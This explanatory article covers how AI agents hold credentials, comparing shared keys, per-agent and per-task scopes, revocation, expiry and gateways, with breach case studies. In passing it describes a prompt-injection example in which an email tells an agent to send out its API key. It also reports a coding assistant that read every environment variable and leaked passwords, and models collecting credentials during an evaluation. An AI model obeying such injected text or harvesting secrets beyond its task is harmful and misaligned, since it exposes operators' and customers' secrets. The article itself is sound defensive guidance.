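# Separate Credentials for AI Agents, and Revocation Compared with Expiry

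## How AI agents get access to tools

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out by calling outside tools, such as a customer database, a payment service or a code repository. To use a tool, the agent presents a credential, which is a secret string or token that the tool accepts as proof that the caller may act. Anyone who copies the credential can act in the agent's place. The resulting harm depends largely on two choices the operator makes beforehand: whether each agent gets its own narrow credential or many agents share a broad one, and whether the operator relies on someone cancelling a stolen credential (revocation) or on the credential running out by itself (expiry).

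A hypothetical company keeps its customer records, invoices, source code and staff files in one cloud account and runs ten agents. The support agent reads customer records and answers tickets. The billing agent issues invoices and refunds. The code review agent reads proposed code changes and comments on them. The other seven handle sales leads, recruiting, purchasing, scheduling, marketing email, monthly reports and server monitoring. When the first agent went live, an engineer created a key with access to the whole account, and later gave the other nine the same key because it already worked.

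An earlier source cited in *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that 45.6% of organisations run AI agents on shared keys, while only 21.9% treat each agent as a separate identity.

### One call from start to finish

A customer asks a support agent why a refund has not arrived. The host program, the ordinary software that runs the agent's model, has already given the model a list of tools and their descriptions. The model responds with a structured request containing a tool name, such as "look up invoice", and an invoice number. This request is only text, so the host program turns it into a network request, attaches the credential and sends it to the tool server, which accepts or refuses the call. If the credential passes the check, the tool server looks up the invoice and returns it. The host program adds the result to the model's context (the text the model works from),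 and the model chooses the next step. Issuing a refund would follow the same steps but end with a payment to the customer.

Many agents handle credentials according to *Authorization* (2026), part of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The agent's client software must send its token with every request. The tool server must confirm that the token is valid and meant for that server, so a token for the calendar fails at the invoice system. An invalid or expired token gets error code 401. A valid token that lacks the needed permission should get a 403. For example, if the token permits only `files:read` and the agent tries to save a file, the error names the missing permission, `files:write`. The client can then ask for a new token, and the specification tells it to request the old permissions together with the new ones, so an agent's access can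 grow as it works.

MCP makes authorization optional, and its authorization rules cover only calls over the web. Under MCP, tools that run on the agent's computer should instead take their credentials from the environment, which is the settings the operating system passes to a running program. Keys are often stored there in plain text.

### Keys, tokens and issuers

The example company's shared credential is an API key, a secret string that a program sends with each request and that usually stays valid until someone deletes it. Most API keys are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has them. If a thief copies the support agent's token to a laptop in another country, the tool server still accepts it.

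MCP builds on a different arrangement, which *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) set out for websites. People were giving outside applications their passwords, and they could cut off one application only by changing the password, which cut off all of them. OAuth adds an issuer, a server that creates credentials and records which of them are revoked (called the authorization server in OAuth). In Hardt's example, a woman wants a printing service to print photos that she keeps on a photo-sharing site. She logs in with the issuer, which gives the printing service a token for the photos, so the service never sees her password.

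The printing service receives an access token, usually short-lived, and presents it with each call. The token carries a scope, the list of actions and data it permits. For example, a token might allow the service to read invoices but not issue refunds. Scope largely determines the blast radius, meaning everything a thief can read, change or spend with one stolen credential. The token also has a time-to-live (TTL), the length of time after issue before it expires. A token issued at 9:00 with a TTL of one hour stops working at 10:00 without anyone having to revoke it.

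The issuer may also supply a refresh token so that the agent can continue after 10:00. The billing agent sends this longer-lived credential only to the issuer, never to a tool server, and receives a new access token that lasts until 11:00. A thief who copies only the access token can use it for the rest of the hour, but one who also gets the refresh token may be able to keep obtaining new access tokens.

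Revocation ends a credential's validity before it expires. For example, if a token issued at 9:00 is stolen, an engineer might cancel it at 9:20. How soon the thief's calls start to fail depends on how the tool server checks tokens. Some servers ask the issuer whether a token is still valid, while others verify the token's signature themselves.

A gateway is a server between agents and tools that checks credentials or holds them for the agents. If the gateway holds them, the support agent asks for "the invoice system" by name and the gateway adds the key before forwarding the request. In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tried to find the hidden key in a gateway of this type made by their employer, Corvic AI. A call to the code-hosting site GitHub went through with the right identity, but they found no credential in the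 agent's environment settings, in the request it had prepared, or in the requests that reached three outside sites. All 16 probes came out as the team expected, though this was a small test by the vendor. By the team's own rating, a gateway does little about a key with too many permissions. That risk fell only from 20 to 15 on a 25-point scale, because a token that can write and delete can still do so when the gateway holds it.

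### The account, the agent and the credential

Phrases like "the agent's account" and "the agent's key" can blur the difference between an account, an agent and a credential. The account owns the data and pays the bill, the agent acts, and the credential is the only one of the three that the tool server necessarily checks. The example company has one account, ten agents and one credential.

If someone steals a copy of the key, switching off the support agent won't stop them, because the key stays valid. Deleting the key cuts off the thief, but also all ten agents that share it. Closing the account would stop everything, including parts of the business unrelated to AI.

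Shared keys also make it harder to tell from the logs who made a call. *API Keys and AI Agents* (2025), a post by Auth0, which sells token storage, gives the example of an agent that deletes an important database record. The log attributes the call to `service-api-key-prod`, which any agent could have used for any user's request. At the example company, calls made with a stolen key would appear under the same name as those of the ten agents.

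The credential also does not identify who wanted the action. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that the person who asked for a task, the model that chose the call, the program that holds the credential and the service that receives the request may be four different parties. They therefore argue that a system should decide permission at each call, and that a valid credential should not be enough. An operator who wants a credential for each agent also has to decide whether "agent" means a configuration or a running copy, because one configuration may run as thousands of simultaneous copies, as Otsuka and colleagues note.

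### How credentials escape

Software leaked credentials long before agents existed, but agents add new places for a key to end up. In *State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), GitGuardian, a company that sells leak detection, counted 28.65 million new secrets in public code on GitHub, and more than 24,000 that MCP servers had exposed in the standard's first full year of adoption. These counts are a vendor's own detections, and some of the detected secrets may not work.

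Agents can leak credentials through logs. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 17,022 skills, which are add-on modules that let an agent use a service, and found 520 that either leaked credentials by accident or came from attackers. Of the 1,371 accidental flaws, 1,007 were debugging lines that print a credential as the program runs. In ordinary software, that output might only reach a developer's screen, but agent frameworks feed it into the model's context, where a later question to the agent can draw it out.

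The best-documented case of 2026 involved configuration files. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks developers for approval before it runs a command, and they can answer "Yes, and don't ask again". TechSpot's *Claude Code's "don't ask again" button is leaking passwords and API keys* (2026) explains that this answer often saves the full command in a settings file inside the project folder. If the command contained a password, the file does too, and the developer may publish it with the project.

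The security company Apiiro found 104,185 public copies of this file, according to Slashdot's *Claude Code's 'Don't Ask Again' File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026). About 1.1% of them (1,122 copies) held secrets. Apiiro counted 1,379 different secrets, including 379 database passwords and 23 keys to Amazon's cloud. In half of the affected projects, the secret had been there for at least 217 days. Apiiro did not test whether the secrets still worked, so these figures measure exposure, not break-ins. One company that the researchers warned confirmed that its key had been live.

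Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied that whenever the program creates a settings file, it sets Git, the tool that tracks a project's files, to ignore that file. On his account, people must have made and published the exposed copies by hand. Apiiro's data fit this poorly, because in 539 of the 1,105 projects it traced, a saved change to the file listed Claude as co-author. A developer may have told the agent to save everything, so the data don't show who decided to include the file. The instruction to ignore the file is also stored in one user's settings on one computer, so it isn't copied with the project.

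Deleting the file does not undo the leak, because old versions stay in the project's history and in other people's copies. Apiiro therefore advises developers to replace every exposed credential before tidying up. Scanners miss some secrets, and TechSpot reports that 215 of them got past two widely used scanners.

Developers also write keys into coding agents' instruction files. Radware's *The New .env* reports live passwords or keys in such files in hundreds of public projects. Agents sometimes find credentials on their own. Udinmwen (2026), in *'I leaked secrets'*, describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it read all of the computer's environment variables and leaked live passwords.

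An attacker can also try to get the key through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that the agent will read. For example, an email to the support agent might include a line telling it to send its API key to an outside address. Models do not reliably distinguish the material they are working on from the instructions they should follow. Kenney and colleagues cite a benchmark in which none of ten defences against such attacks proved robust. A gateway can keep the key out of the agent's reach, but hidden text can still tell the billing agent to issue a refund, which the attacker can do without the key.

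The last route is through suppliers. Of the 520 skills that Chen and colleagues flagged, 83 were malicious, and the marketplace removed all 83 after the researchers reported them. Many agent frameworks run skills directly on the user's computer with the user's own permissions, so an installed skill can read the environment settings and the files where cloud keys are usually stored. Companies that host other people's agents and models are a more valuable target because they hold many customers' credentials in one place. In June 2024 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that intruders had gained access to secrets its users had stored there, and advised users to replace them. Kenney and colleagues caution that the disclosure does not show that the intruders took or used every secret.

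### Why a stolen agent credential differs from a stolen login

Someone who steals a person's logged-in session faces some of the same limits as that person. The session often ends when the person logs out, and the service may ask for a code from the person's phone before it moves money. The person may also notice a message they never wrote, and a burst of activity at three in the morning looks odd.

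Few of these limits apply to the billing agent, which works through the night, never logs out and has no phone. Otsuka and colleagues describe agents that take irreversible actions at machine speed, mostly without continuous human supervision. An agent that makes five calls a second makes 18,000 in an hour, while a person who clicks once every ten seconds makes 360 clicks. Auth0 warns that at such speeds a small leak can become a large automated attack before anyone steps in.

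A thief can also use a script to make calls quickly through a stolen human session, but thousands of calls an hour from one employee's login would stand out, while the same traffic from an agent's key may be normal. Agents are also less regular than older automated programs. The same model can produce different outputs from the same input, which makes it harder to define normal behavior and raise an alarm when something departs from it. These factors tend to lengthen the detection time, the period between the theft of a credential and the defender's discovery of the theft. Detection is even harder at the example company because ten agents doing different jobs share one key, and the monitoring team would have to pick out the thief's calls from their combined traffic.

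## What a separate credential for each agent limits

The example company could replace its shared key with ten keys, one for each agent. A thief who stole one key would then reach less, but only if each new key permitted less than the shared one. People usually recommend separate keys for this protection, but if an engineer gives all ten access to the whole account, a thief with any one of them can still reach everything.

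Giving ten agents separate full-access keys is still better than having them share one. The company can revoke the support agent's key while the other nine agents keep working, and its logs show which agent's key made each call. It can also cap each agent's spending if the service allows separate caps. Zitadel's *AI Agent Identity*, a post by the founder of an identity software company, calls this arrangement "Halfway" because it fixes attribution but doesn't reduce the damage a compromised agent can do.

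| | One shared key | Ten keys with full access | Ten keys, each for one job |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a thief reaches with one key | The whole account | The whole account | One agent's data and actions |
| Agents that stop when the company revokes it | Ten | One | One |
| Name in the logs | The same for all ten | One per agent | One per agent |
| Spending cap | One for all ten | One per agent, if the service offers it | One per agent, if the service offers it |

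### Expected loss with ten agents

A small calculation shows how much the loss from a leaked key depends on the key's scope. Suppose each agent keeps its own copy of a key, and each copy independently has a probability p = 0.02 of leaking during some period. Let S be the value of everything in the account, and assume a thief takes or destroys whatever the stolen key can reach. The numbers are invented, but the comparison between arrangements doesn't depend much on them.

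With one shared key, the company avoids a loss only if none of the ten copies leaks. The probability of that is 0.98^10, or about 0.817, so the expected loss is (1 − 0.98^10)S, or about 0.183S.

Now give each agent a key to its own tenth of the account, with no overlap. Each key has a 2% chance of costing the company S/10, and there are ten of them, so the expected loss is 10 × 0.02 × S/10 = 0.02S. That is about a ninth of the loss with the shared key. (If leaks were rarer, the ratio would approach ten, the number of agents.)

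With separate keys, the chance that at least one leaks is still 18.3%. If each key opens only part of S, each theft exposes less, and the company loses everything only if all ten keys leak. If all ten have full access, any single leak exposes all of S, and the expected loss is again 0.183S.

Real companies fall in between, because their agents need some of the same data. If k keys give access to a piece of data, the probability of losing it is 1 − 0.98^k. Suppose customer records make up half of the account's value, and five agents need them: support, billing, sales leads, marketing email and monthly reports. The probability of losing the records is then 1 − 0.98^5, or about 9.6%. If the rest of the account is divided among the agents without overlap, the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.096S + 0.5 × 0.02S, or about 0.058S. That's almost three times the expected loss with perfectly separate shares,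 but less than a third of the expected loss with the shared key.

Overlap also tends to grow. Surapani and colleagues describe an agent that is approved to read a calendar and later gains access to email, files or payments. This can happen without anyone deploying new code, so they recommend a fresh approval whenever someone adds a tool.

The calculation above assumes that keys leak one at a time. Many companies keep all their keys in one place, such as a secrets manager (a service that stores passwords and keys) or a supplier that runs the agents for them. If there is also a 5% chance that this common store leaks everything, the expected loss rises to (1 − 0.95 × 0.98^10)S, about 0.224S, with the shared key, and to (1 − 0.95 × 0.98)S, about 0.069S, with separate, narrow keys.

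Separation now cuts the loss to about a third instead of a ninth. Of the remaining 0.069S, 0.05S comes from the store, and dividing the account more finely won't reduce that part. The supplier breaches of 2025 and 2026 are real examples of this case.

### What ten keys change even with full access

Separate keys make revocation less disruptive, whatever their scopes. With the shared key, there is an 18.3% chance that the company has to revoke it and stop ten agents, an average of 1.83 stopped agents. With separate keys, the average is 10 × 0.02, or 0.2. An engineer who merely suspects that the support agent's key has leaked also has less reason to hesitate, because revoking it would only delay some replies to customers. Revoking a shared key on the same suspicion would also stop invoicing and server monitoring.

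Separate credentials also make logs more useful. A log entry shows which key made a call, but not which person or program used it, so a thief's calls with the support agent's key look like the support agent's own. The company still knows which agent's key leaked and where to start looking. Odd behaviour is easier to spot, since a change to the source code made with the scheduling agent's key is suspicious.

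This only works if the key belongs to the agent alone. According to Zitadel, the most common arrangement is that someone pastes a personal access token into the agent's environment. The agent's actions then appear in the logs under an employee's name, and the agent can often reach everything the employee can. Surapani and colleagues also describe the problem of "shadow agents", which staff run without registering them, often on a shared key.

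Spending caps depend most on the provider, because many providers attach limits to a whole project or account. OpenAI introduced hard spend limits for organisations and projects on 22 July 2026, according to its *Changelog*. Once tracked spending reaches a hard limit, further requests fail. Enforcement takes a little time, according to OpenAI's *Spend limits*, so the bill can slightly exceed the cap. An operator has to turn on hard enforcement, because an ordinary spend alert sends a message and lets requests continue.

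OpenAI's documentation is inconsistent about whether a single key can have its own cap. Its *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* lists an error code for a key that has reached its own monthly hard limit, while the spend-limits guide describes limits only for organisations and projects. An operator should confirm that a per-key cap exists in their account before relying on it. OpenAI has let customers see usage and costs for each key since 4 August 2026.

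Anthropic applies the cap to the workspace, a subdivision of a customer's account, rather than to individual keys. Anthropic's *Workspaces* gives one exception, the Claude Code workspace, which supports monthly limits for each user. Some tool providers do cap individual keys. For example, Speechify, which sells text-to-speech, lets customers set a monthly limit for a key and a separate budget for the workspace that contains it.

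If the example company keeps all ten keys in one workspace with a monthly cap of $10,000, a thief with any key can spend whatever remains of the cap, and then all ten agents stop. If the company instead gives each key its own workspace with a monthly cap of $1,000, the thief can spend at most about $1,000 and stop only one agent.

The same reasoning applies to rate limits, which restrict how many requests a customer can send per minute. OpenAI sets them for organisations and projects, and Mistral AI's *Manage Workspace usage and limits* explains that all keys in a workspace share one allowance. A thief who sends requests as fast as possible with one agent's key can use up the allowance the other agents share. Separate workspaces don't fully solve this at Anthropic, which checks each request against both the workspace's limit and the organisation's. The customer would have to set each workspace's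 limit low enough that no single workspace can use up the organisation's limit.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic divide an account

An agent normally needs a credential for its model provider as well as credentials for its tools. A thief who steals the credential for the model provider can run up charges and may also be able to read files the customer has uploaded to the provider.

OpenAI divides a customer's organisation into projects. Files and conversation threads belong to one project, and ordinary members of other projects can't open them. OpenAI's *Managing projects in the API platform* describes service accounts, which are identities for programs instead of people. Each service account belongs to one project, and its keys don't work in any other. By default, these keys can read and write everything in the project. If the support and recruiting agents have separate service accounts in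 the same project, each agent can therefore read and change the other's files until someone restricts its key's permissions.

OpenAI's *Manage service accounts with Terraform* describes one way to narrow a key's access (Terraform is a tool that sets up cloud services from written configuration files). An engineer creates a service account with no permissions and defines a role whose only permission is to request responses from a model. The engineer then adds the account to a group that has this role and creates a key with its own list of scopes, which can reduce what the role permits but can't add to it. Every account in the group gets the same role, so a company that puts all ten agents in one group again has ten keys with identical access.

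The simpler method is to give each agent its own project. OpenAI allows 2,000 projects by default, which is enough for ten agents but not for a new project each time an agent starts a task. Since 15 September 2026, administrators have also been able to allow only service-account keys. This rule applies only to new keys, so an old shared key keeps working.

Anthropic allows 100 workspaces by default. Files, batches of requests and skills belong to a workspace, and each request can use only the resources of the workspace where it runs. Anthropic's *Authentication* distinguishes three types of key:

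- A personal key acts as one person and stops working when that person loses access to the organisation.
- A service account key acts as a service account and stops working when an administrator archives the account.
- A legacy workspace key belongs to nobody, and keeps working after the employee who created it has left.

Anthropic recommends service account keys for automated work, but these keys don't necessarily keep agents apart. Every service account automatically has access to the organisation's Default Workspace, and whoever creates a key can either limit it to one workspace or let it work wherever the account has access. If an engineer chooses the wider option for the recruiting agent, the agent's key also gives access to whatever the company keeps in the Default Workspace.

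Some keys have a fixed scope. Anthropic's *Create an Admin API key* explains that an admin key made in the Claude Console gives full access to every endpoint (function of the service) that accepts such keys. Ten agents that each had their own admin key would have separate log entries but the same access.

Tool providers vary in the same way. GitHub's fine-grained personal access tokens let their creator choose the repositories and permissions, so the code review agent can have a token that reads one repository and comments on proposed changes there.

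### Identities without stored keys

An ordinary key is a secret that someone has to store, even if it belongs to one agent and permits very little. Workload identity federation avoids this by relying on an identity that the agent's computer already has. Cloud platforms can issue each workload (a running program) a signed token that identifies it.

Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* describes the exchange. The cloud platform gives the billing agent's program a signed identity token. The program sends the token to Anthropic, which checks the signature and compares the token's details with a rule written earlier by the company using the agent. For instance, the rule might allow the program called "billing" in the production system to act as the billing service account. If both checks pass, Anthropic returns a short-lived access token for that service account. Anthropic's *Secure access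 to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026) adds that the audit logs record each exchange and request under the service account.

OpenAI offers a similar exchange. It accepts an identity token that GitHub issued to a single job in GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running automated jobs, so the exchange can apply to a unit as small as one job.

Federation doesn't guarantee that agents are kept separate. Anthropic's rules can match programs by the beginning of their names, and a pattern loose enough to match all ten agents would put them all under one service account again. A federated token also has the same permissions by default as a workspace key, so the company has to narrow them if it wants the agents to have less access.

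The old shared key may stay in use without anyone noticing. Anthropic's client software looks for an API key in the environment settings before it tries federation, so if an engineer sets up ten service accounts but leaves the shared key in place, all ten agents keep using it. Anthropic advises customers to remove the key everywhere, check which credential the software picks, and then delete the key.

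### One token for one tool server

MCP requires that each token work at only one tool server, which divides access by tool. The agent's client names the server when it asks the issuer for a token, and the issuer records that server in the token as the intended audience. A dishonest tool server operator therefore can't use the tokens it receives at other servers.

Under the audience rule, a calendar token may still permit every action on the calendar unless the issuer also narrows its scope. Ten agents could also present the same calendar token without breaking the rule, and someone reading the calendar's logs still couldn't tell which agent took each action.

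The audience rule also covers only the connection between the agent and the tool server. A tool server that fetches data from Salesforce or GitHub has to log in there with another credential, because MCP doesn't let it forward the token it received. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, notes that MCP had not yet fully standardised this second login, so developers often built their own. If the developer uses one broad GitHub key for all ten agents, their requests appear to GitHub to come from a single caller. To find out which agent did what, the company would need the tool server's logs.

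A separate credential can also be anonymous. MCP first relied on open registration, which let any client sign up with a server and receive credentials. South calls this a critical security flaw because it produces large numbers of clients that nobody can identify. According to Zitadel, the protocol's November 2025 version instead recommends that a client identify itself with a published description, and keeps open registration for older software.

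### Credentials for one user or one task

A separate credential for each agent can still allow too much access. The support agent answers questions from thousands of customers, so a key that covers its whole job gives it access to all of their records, even though each conversation concerns only one customer.

OAuth has supported narrower grants since 2020 through token exchange. The agent sends the issuer two tokens, one for the user and one for itself. The issuer returns a third token that identifies both and carries only the permissions the issuer's policy allows. If the support agent gets such a token for each conversation, a thief who copies one can reach only one customer's records, and the logs can record both the customer and the agent.

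The standard permits this arrangement but doesn't enforce it. The agent's own token is optional, and the issuer's policy determines whether the new token is narrower than the old one. Tool servers have to read and log both identities, and many don't. Zitadel says its current product doesn't separate delegation, where the token identifies both the agent and the user, from impersonation, where the agent is indistinguishable from the user.

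Agents that work for a group are harder still, because members of a shared chat channel may have different permissions. South found no popular protocol for an agent that serves all of them. In Claude Tag, an Anthropic product in public beta, Claude has a separate identity for each Slack channel. When Claude connects to Google Cloud from Slack, its token identifies the customer's organisation and Claude's identity in that channel.

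A company can also issue a credential for a single task. Zitadel gives the example of read access to three repositories that ends when the agent's run finishes. Ordinary OAuth scopes are too broad for this. Surapani and colleagues point out that a scope such as `email.send` doesn't limit the recipients or purpose of the email. Google Drive has scopes for the whole drive and for individual files, but none for three particular folders.

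The company can work around the gap in Google Drive in two ways. It can give the agent its own Google account and share only the three folders with that account, so that Google enforces the boundary. Or it can run its own connector, a small gateway between the agent and Drive that checks each call against a list of permitted folders. The separate account needs no new software, but it can't restrict access to a single task.

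Surapani and colleagues would go further and issue authority only when a specific action requires it. An agent needs some credential before it can request that authority, so they give it a starting credential that proves which program is asking and permits nothing else. The issuer grants the authority to act only after checking the user, the policy and the requested call. A thief with the starting credential could still make requests in the agent's name, but each would have to pass those checks.

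Finer credentials create more work if a person has to approve them. South expects that users will face thousands of authorisation requests as agents multiply, and will start approving them by reflex. A manager who clicks "yes" to every request has in effect granted broad access. Narrow credentials for each task therefore make most sense where software can apply a written policy and ask a person only about rare, high-impact actions.

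### Sub-agents

An agent may start other agents to do parts of its work. The monthly reports agent, for example, could ask one sub-agent to collect invoice totals and another to draft the text. If both receive a copy of the parent's credential, three copies can leak, and each gives access to everything the parent can reach. If each copy has a 2% chance of leaking, as in the earlier calculation, the probability that at least one leaks is 1 − 0.98^3, or about 5.9%.

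The remedy is to narrow the permissions at every step, which Otsuka and colleagues and others call attenuation. The sub-agent that drafts the text needs no access to the invoice system, and the one that collects totals needs to read invoices but not to issue refunds. Attenuation reduces what each leaked credential exposes, though not the number of credentials that can leak.

Macaroons, a type of token that predates AI agents, suit delegation between agents well. Whoever holds a macaroon can add restrictions to it before passing it on, and the recipient can't remove them. The reports agent could add "read invoices only, until 10:00, at most 20 calls" and hand the result to its sub-agent without contacting the issuer. The restrictions work only if the invoice system can check them. Otsuka and colleagues report that no deployed standard lets a tool server verify a chain of several such handovers,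 so a company that wants to narrow access this way across different suppliers' systems mostly has to build the mechanism itself. Revoking access down such a chain is also difficult.

### The objection that more keys are harder to manage

Giving each agent its own key adds work, because someone has to create, store, replace and eventually delete every key. Each additional key may also be one more secret to lose. Companies already have a great many. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million non-human identities in businesses, which found 144 of them for every human identity.

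Giving each agent its own key creates more secrets to protect, but it need not raise the chance that one leaks. Ten agents that share a key already store it in ten places, and ten separate keys would be stored in those same places.

The chance that any one key leaks might rise, perhaps because staff handle ten keys more carelessly than one. With narrow keys that don't overlap, the expected loss is that probability times S, so the probability would have to rise from 2% to more than 18.3% before the shared key became safer. The company might also set up a common store only because it now has ten keys to look after. That store would need roughly a 17% chance of leaking everything to cancel the benefit of separate keys.

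Full-access keys have no such margin. Their expected loss starts at 0.183S, the same as the shared key's, so any rise in the leak probability pushes it above the shared key's. A company that creates ten full-access keys has to weigh that increase against easier revocation and clearer logs.

The more serious part of the objection is that an agent can go out of use without anyone deleting its key. Anthropic's service account keys help somewhat, because they stop working when an administrator archives the account, but the administrator has to remember to do that. Since 10 September 2026, OpenAI has let administrators set a maximum lifetime for new keys. Neither measure replaces an inventory of agents. Surapani and colleagues also warn that heavy procedures push people to run agents in secret, so a company should make it easier to get a narrow key than to borrow a broad one.

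Federation is the providers' main reply to the objection, since it gives each agent an identity without adding another key to store. Anthropic's announcement says there are no static Anthropic credentials to create, rotate or leak. That is accurate for Anthropic's own credentials, but the *Authentication* page warns that a long-lived secret one step earlier in the chain can undermine the arrangement.

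In a tutorial from WSO2, which makes identity software, an agent logs in to WSO2's server with an agent ID and a secret, receives a signed token, and exchanges it for a short-lived Claude token. This process uses no Anthropic key, but a thief who steals the agent's WSO2 secret can repeat the steps and obtain new Claude tokens. A company using this setup still has to protect a secret for each agent, although it now manages them all in one system.

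### Gateways that hold the keys

A gateway instead keeps the tools' keys away from the agents. Auth0 sells a version called Token Vault. A user links a Google account once, and Auth0 stores the resulting Google tokens. When the agent needs the user's calendar, the application sends Auth0 a refresh token and gets back an access token for Google. The application no longer has to store anyone's Google credentials, but it must protect the Auth0 refresh token.

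A gateway is especially useful for tools with poor access controls. Suppose the example company's invoicing system offers only one key, with full access. The gateway can hold that key, allow the support agent to look up invoices and the billing agent to issue refunds, and record which agent made each call. A gateway can also track spending more finely than a model provider does. OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, shows spending and budget progress for each key.

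All this requires the gateway to identify which agent is calling. If the ten agents share one gateway password, a thief who steals it can do whatever any of them could do, so the company has moved the shared-key problem to the gateway. Each agent therefore needs its own gateway credential, with its own list of permitted actions.

The gateway is also a common store, so the earlier figures apply to it. If it has a 5% chance of leaking everything and each agent's gateway credential has a 2% chance of leaking, the expected loss is 0.069S, the same as for ten narrow keys with a common store behind them. The gateway does better only if its credentials are harder to steal than ordinary keys, or less useful to a thief, for example because the gateway refuses calls from outside the company's network. Some ordinary keys can have this protection too. Anthropic, for example, lets customers restrict the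 network addresses from which a key works. Even if no agent's credential leaked, the expected loss would be 0.05S, which is more than the 0.02S for narrow keys stored only with their agents. A gateway is a clear improvement on a shared key, but whether it improves on separate keys depends on how well its operator protects it.

Google or GitHub also receives every call from the gateway's account, so its records no longer distinguish the agents. The company then depends on the gateway's own records. Zitadel recommends using both kinds of control for this reason. In its Google Drive example, the connector's Google account can open only certain folders, which limits the damage if someone takes over the connector. The connector checks each call against what the employee approved for that run. It also logs the agent, the employee and an identifier for the approval, so that an investigator can match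 its entries with the records of the system that issued the agent's token.

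## What stolen credentials reached in the breaches of 2025 and 2026

The calculation with ten agents allowed for a small chance that a shared store would leak every key in it. Three recent breaches involved such stores. In August 2025 a thief used tokens held by the supplier of a website chatbot to copy sales records belonging to the supplier's customers. In spring 2026 an intruder used a token held by an AI office tool to get into Vercel, which hosts other companies' websites and applications. In July 2026 OpenAI's models collected credentials inside Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation.

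The companies affected in these cases published enough to show how far particular credentials reached and what stayed open after someone revoked them. The cases aren't enough to estimate how often thieves steal agents' credentials, or how much narrow credentials reduce losses on average. A company has little reason to publish a report about a narrow token that let a thief read only one calendar, so the well-known cases tend to involve broad access.

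### Salesloft Drift

Drift is an AI chat product that companies put on their websites. It is owned by Salesloft, a sales software company. Many customers connected Drift to Salesforce, where they keep sales and support records. Each customer approved its own connection through OAuth, so Drift held separate tokens for each one.

Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* reports the findings of Mandiant, which Salesloft hired to investigate. An intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025, then entered Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took the tokens for customers' connections. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) traces the link between the two systems to secrets for the cloud environment that Salesloft had stored in GitHub. Customers had no control over this. CyberScoop reported in September 2025 that Salesloft had not explained why the tokens were in the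 cloud environment.

The Salesforce tokens gave the thief access to customer accounts, user lists, sales opportunities and support cases. In *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Google's threat intelligence group report that the thief exported large volumes of this data from numerous companies, then searched it for more credentials, including Amazon cloud keys, passwords and tokens for the data service Snowflake. They judge that the campaign's main purpose was to collect credentials.

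The thief also had tokens for Drift's email feature, and on 9 August used them to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Those tokens worked only for mailboxes that someone had connected to Drift, and this narrow scope kept the thief out of all other mailboxes at the same companies.

The Salesforce thefts ran from 8 August until at least 18 August. On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. The stolen tokens therefore worked for up to 12 days after their first known use. Neither Salesloft nor Google says when the tokens were stolen, so the thief may have had them longer.

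The revocation ended the thief's access to Salesforce through Drift, but three other routes remained open. One was through Drift's connections to other services. Salesloft first told customers who didn't use the Salesforce connection that the incident did not affect them, but on 28 August Google's investigators confirmed that the thief had the email tokens too, and Google revoked those. The email tokens had remained valid for about 19 days after the thief first used them, and for about eight days after the Salesforce tokens stopped working. Google then advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as potentially compromised.

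Attackers could also get in through API keys that some customers had pasted into Drift to connect other services. Salesloft could cut off the OAuth connections centrally by replacing Drift's own client keys, which made all the affected tokens invalid. But only the service that issued an API key could disable it, so each customer had to revoke its own keys at each service.

The last route was through credentials in the stolen data. Some affected companies reported that their support records contained passwords and API keys, according to the law firm McDermott's client alert, *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*. Revoking Drift's token would not have disabled an Amazon key that a customer had put in a support ticket. Larsen and colleagues saw the thief looking for such secrets, but they do not report a later break-in that used one.

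After the tokens were cut off, administrators had to reconnect Drift to Salesforce by hand. Salesforce also disconnected Salesloft's main product as a precaution, although Salesloft had found no sign of misuse there, and sales staff's activity stopped syncing to Salesforce. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and brought it back on 16 September.

Each Drift customer had its own token, much as each agent at the example company would if the company gave it its own key. The separation didn't help because the thief reached the place where the supplier kept every customer's token. It would have helped if the thief had stolen a single token from one customer.

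A narrower scope could have helped more. A token that let Drift create sales leads but not read old support cases would have kept the thief from reading the passwords in them. Whether a customer could have restricted Drift this way depends on which features they used.

Restricting the tokens to certain network addresses might have helped most. Salesloft says all genuine Drift traffic came from a published list of addresses. The thief's calls came from rented cloud servers and Tor, a network that hides a caller's location. A customer's Salesforce account would have refused those calls if it had accepted Drift's tokens only from the listed addresses. An intruder who could send requests from inside Drift's cloud environment might still have got through.

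### Vercel and Context.ai

In June 2025 the AI company Context.ai released an office suite whose agents could build presentations, documents and spreadsheets, and act in a user's other applications. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted the suite "Allow All" permissions. Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, but its Google Workspace settings appear to have let an employee grant such broad permissions.

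An intruder broke into Context.ai's Amazon cloud environment and probably took the OAuth tokens of some users of Context.ai's suite. Vercel (2026) reports that the intruder took over a Vercel employee's Google Workspace account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and moved from there into Vercel's internal systems. The intruder then read environment variables, the settings where Vercel's customers keep keys and passwords for their applications.

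Vercel's customers can mark a variable as "sensitive", which prevents anyone from reading its value later. The intruder got variables without that mark. According to *The Vercel Breach* (2026), an analysis by the security vendor Trend Micro, the mark was off by default and developers had to turn it on for each secret. The access that one employee granted to an AI tool thus exposed the secrets of companies that had no dealings with the tool's maker.

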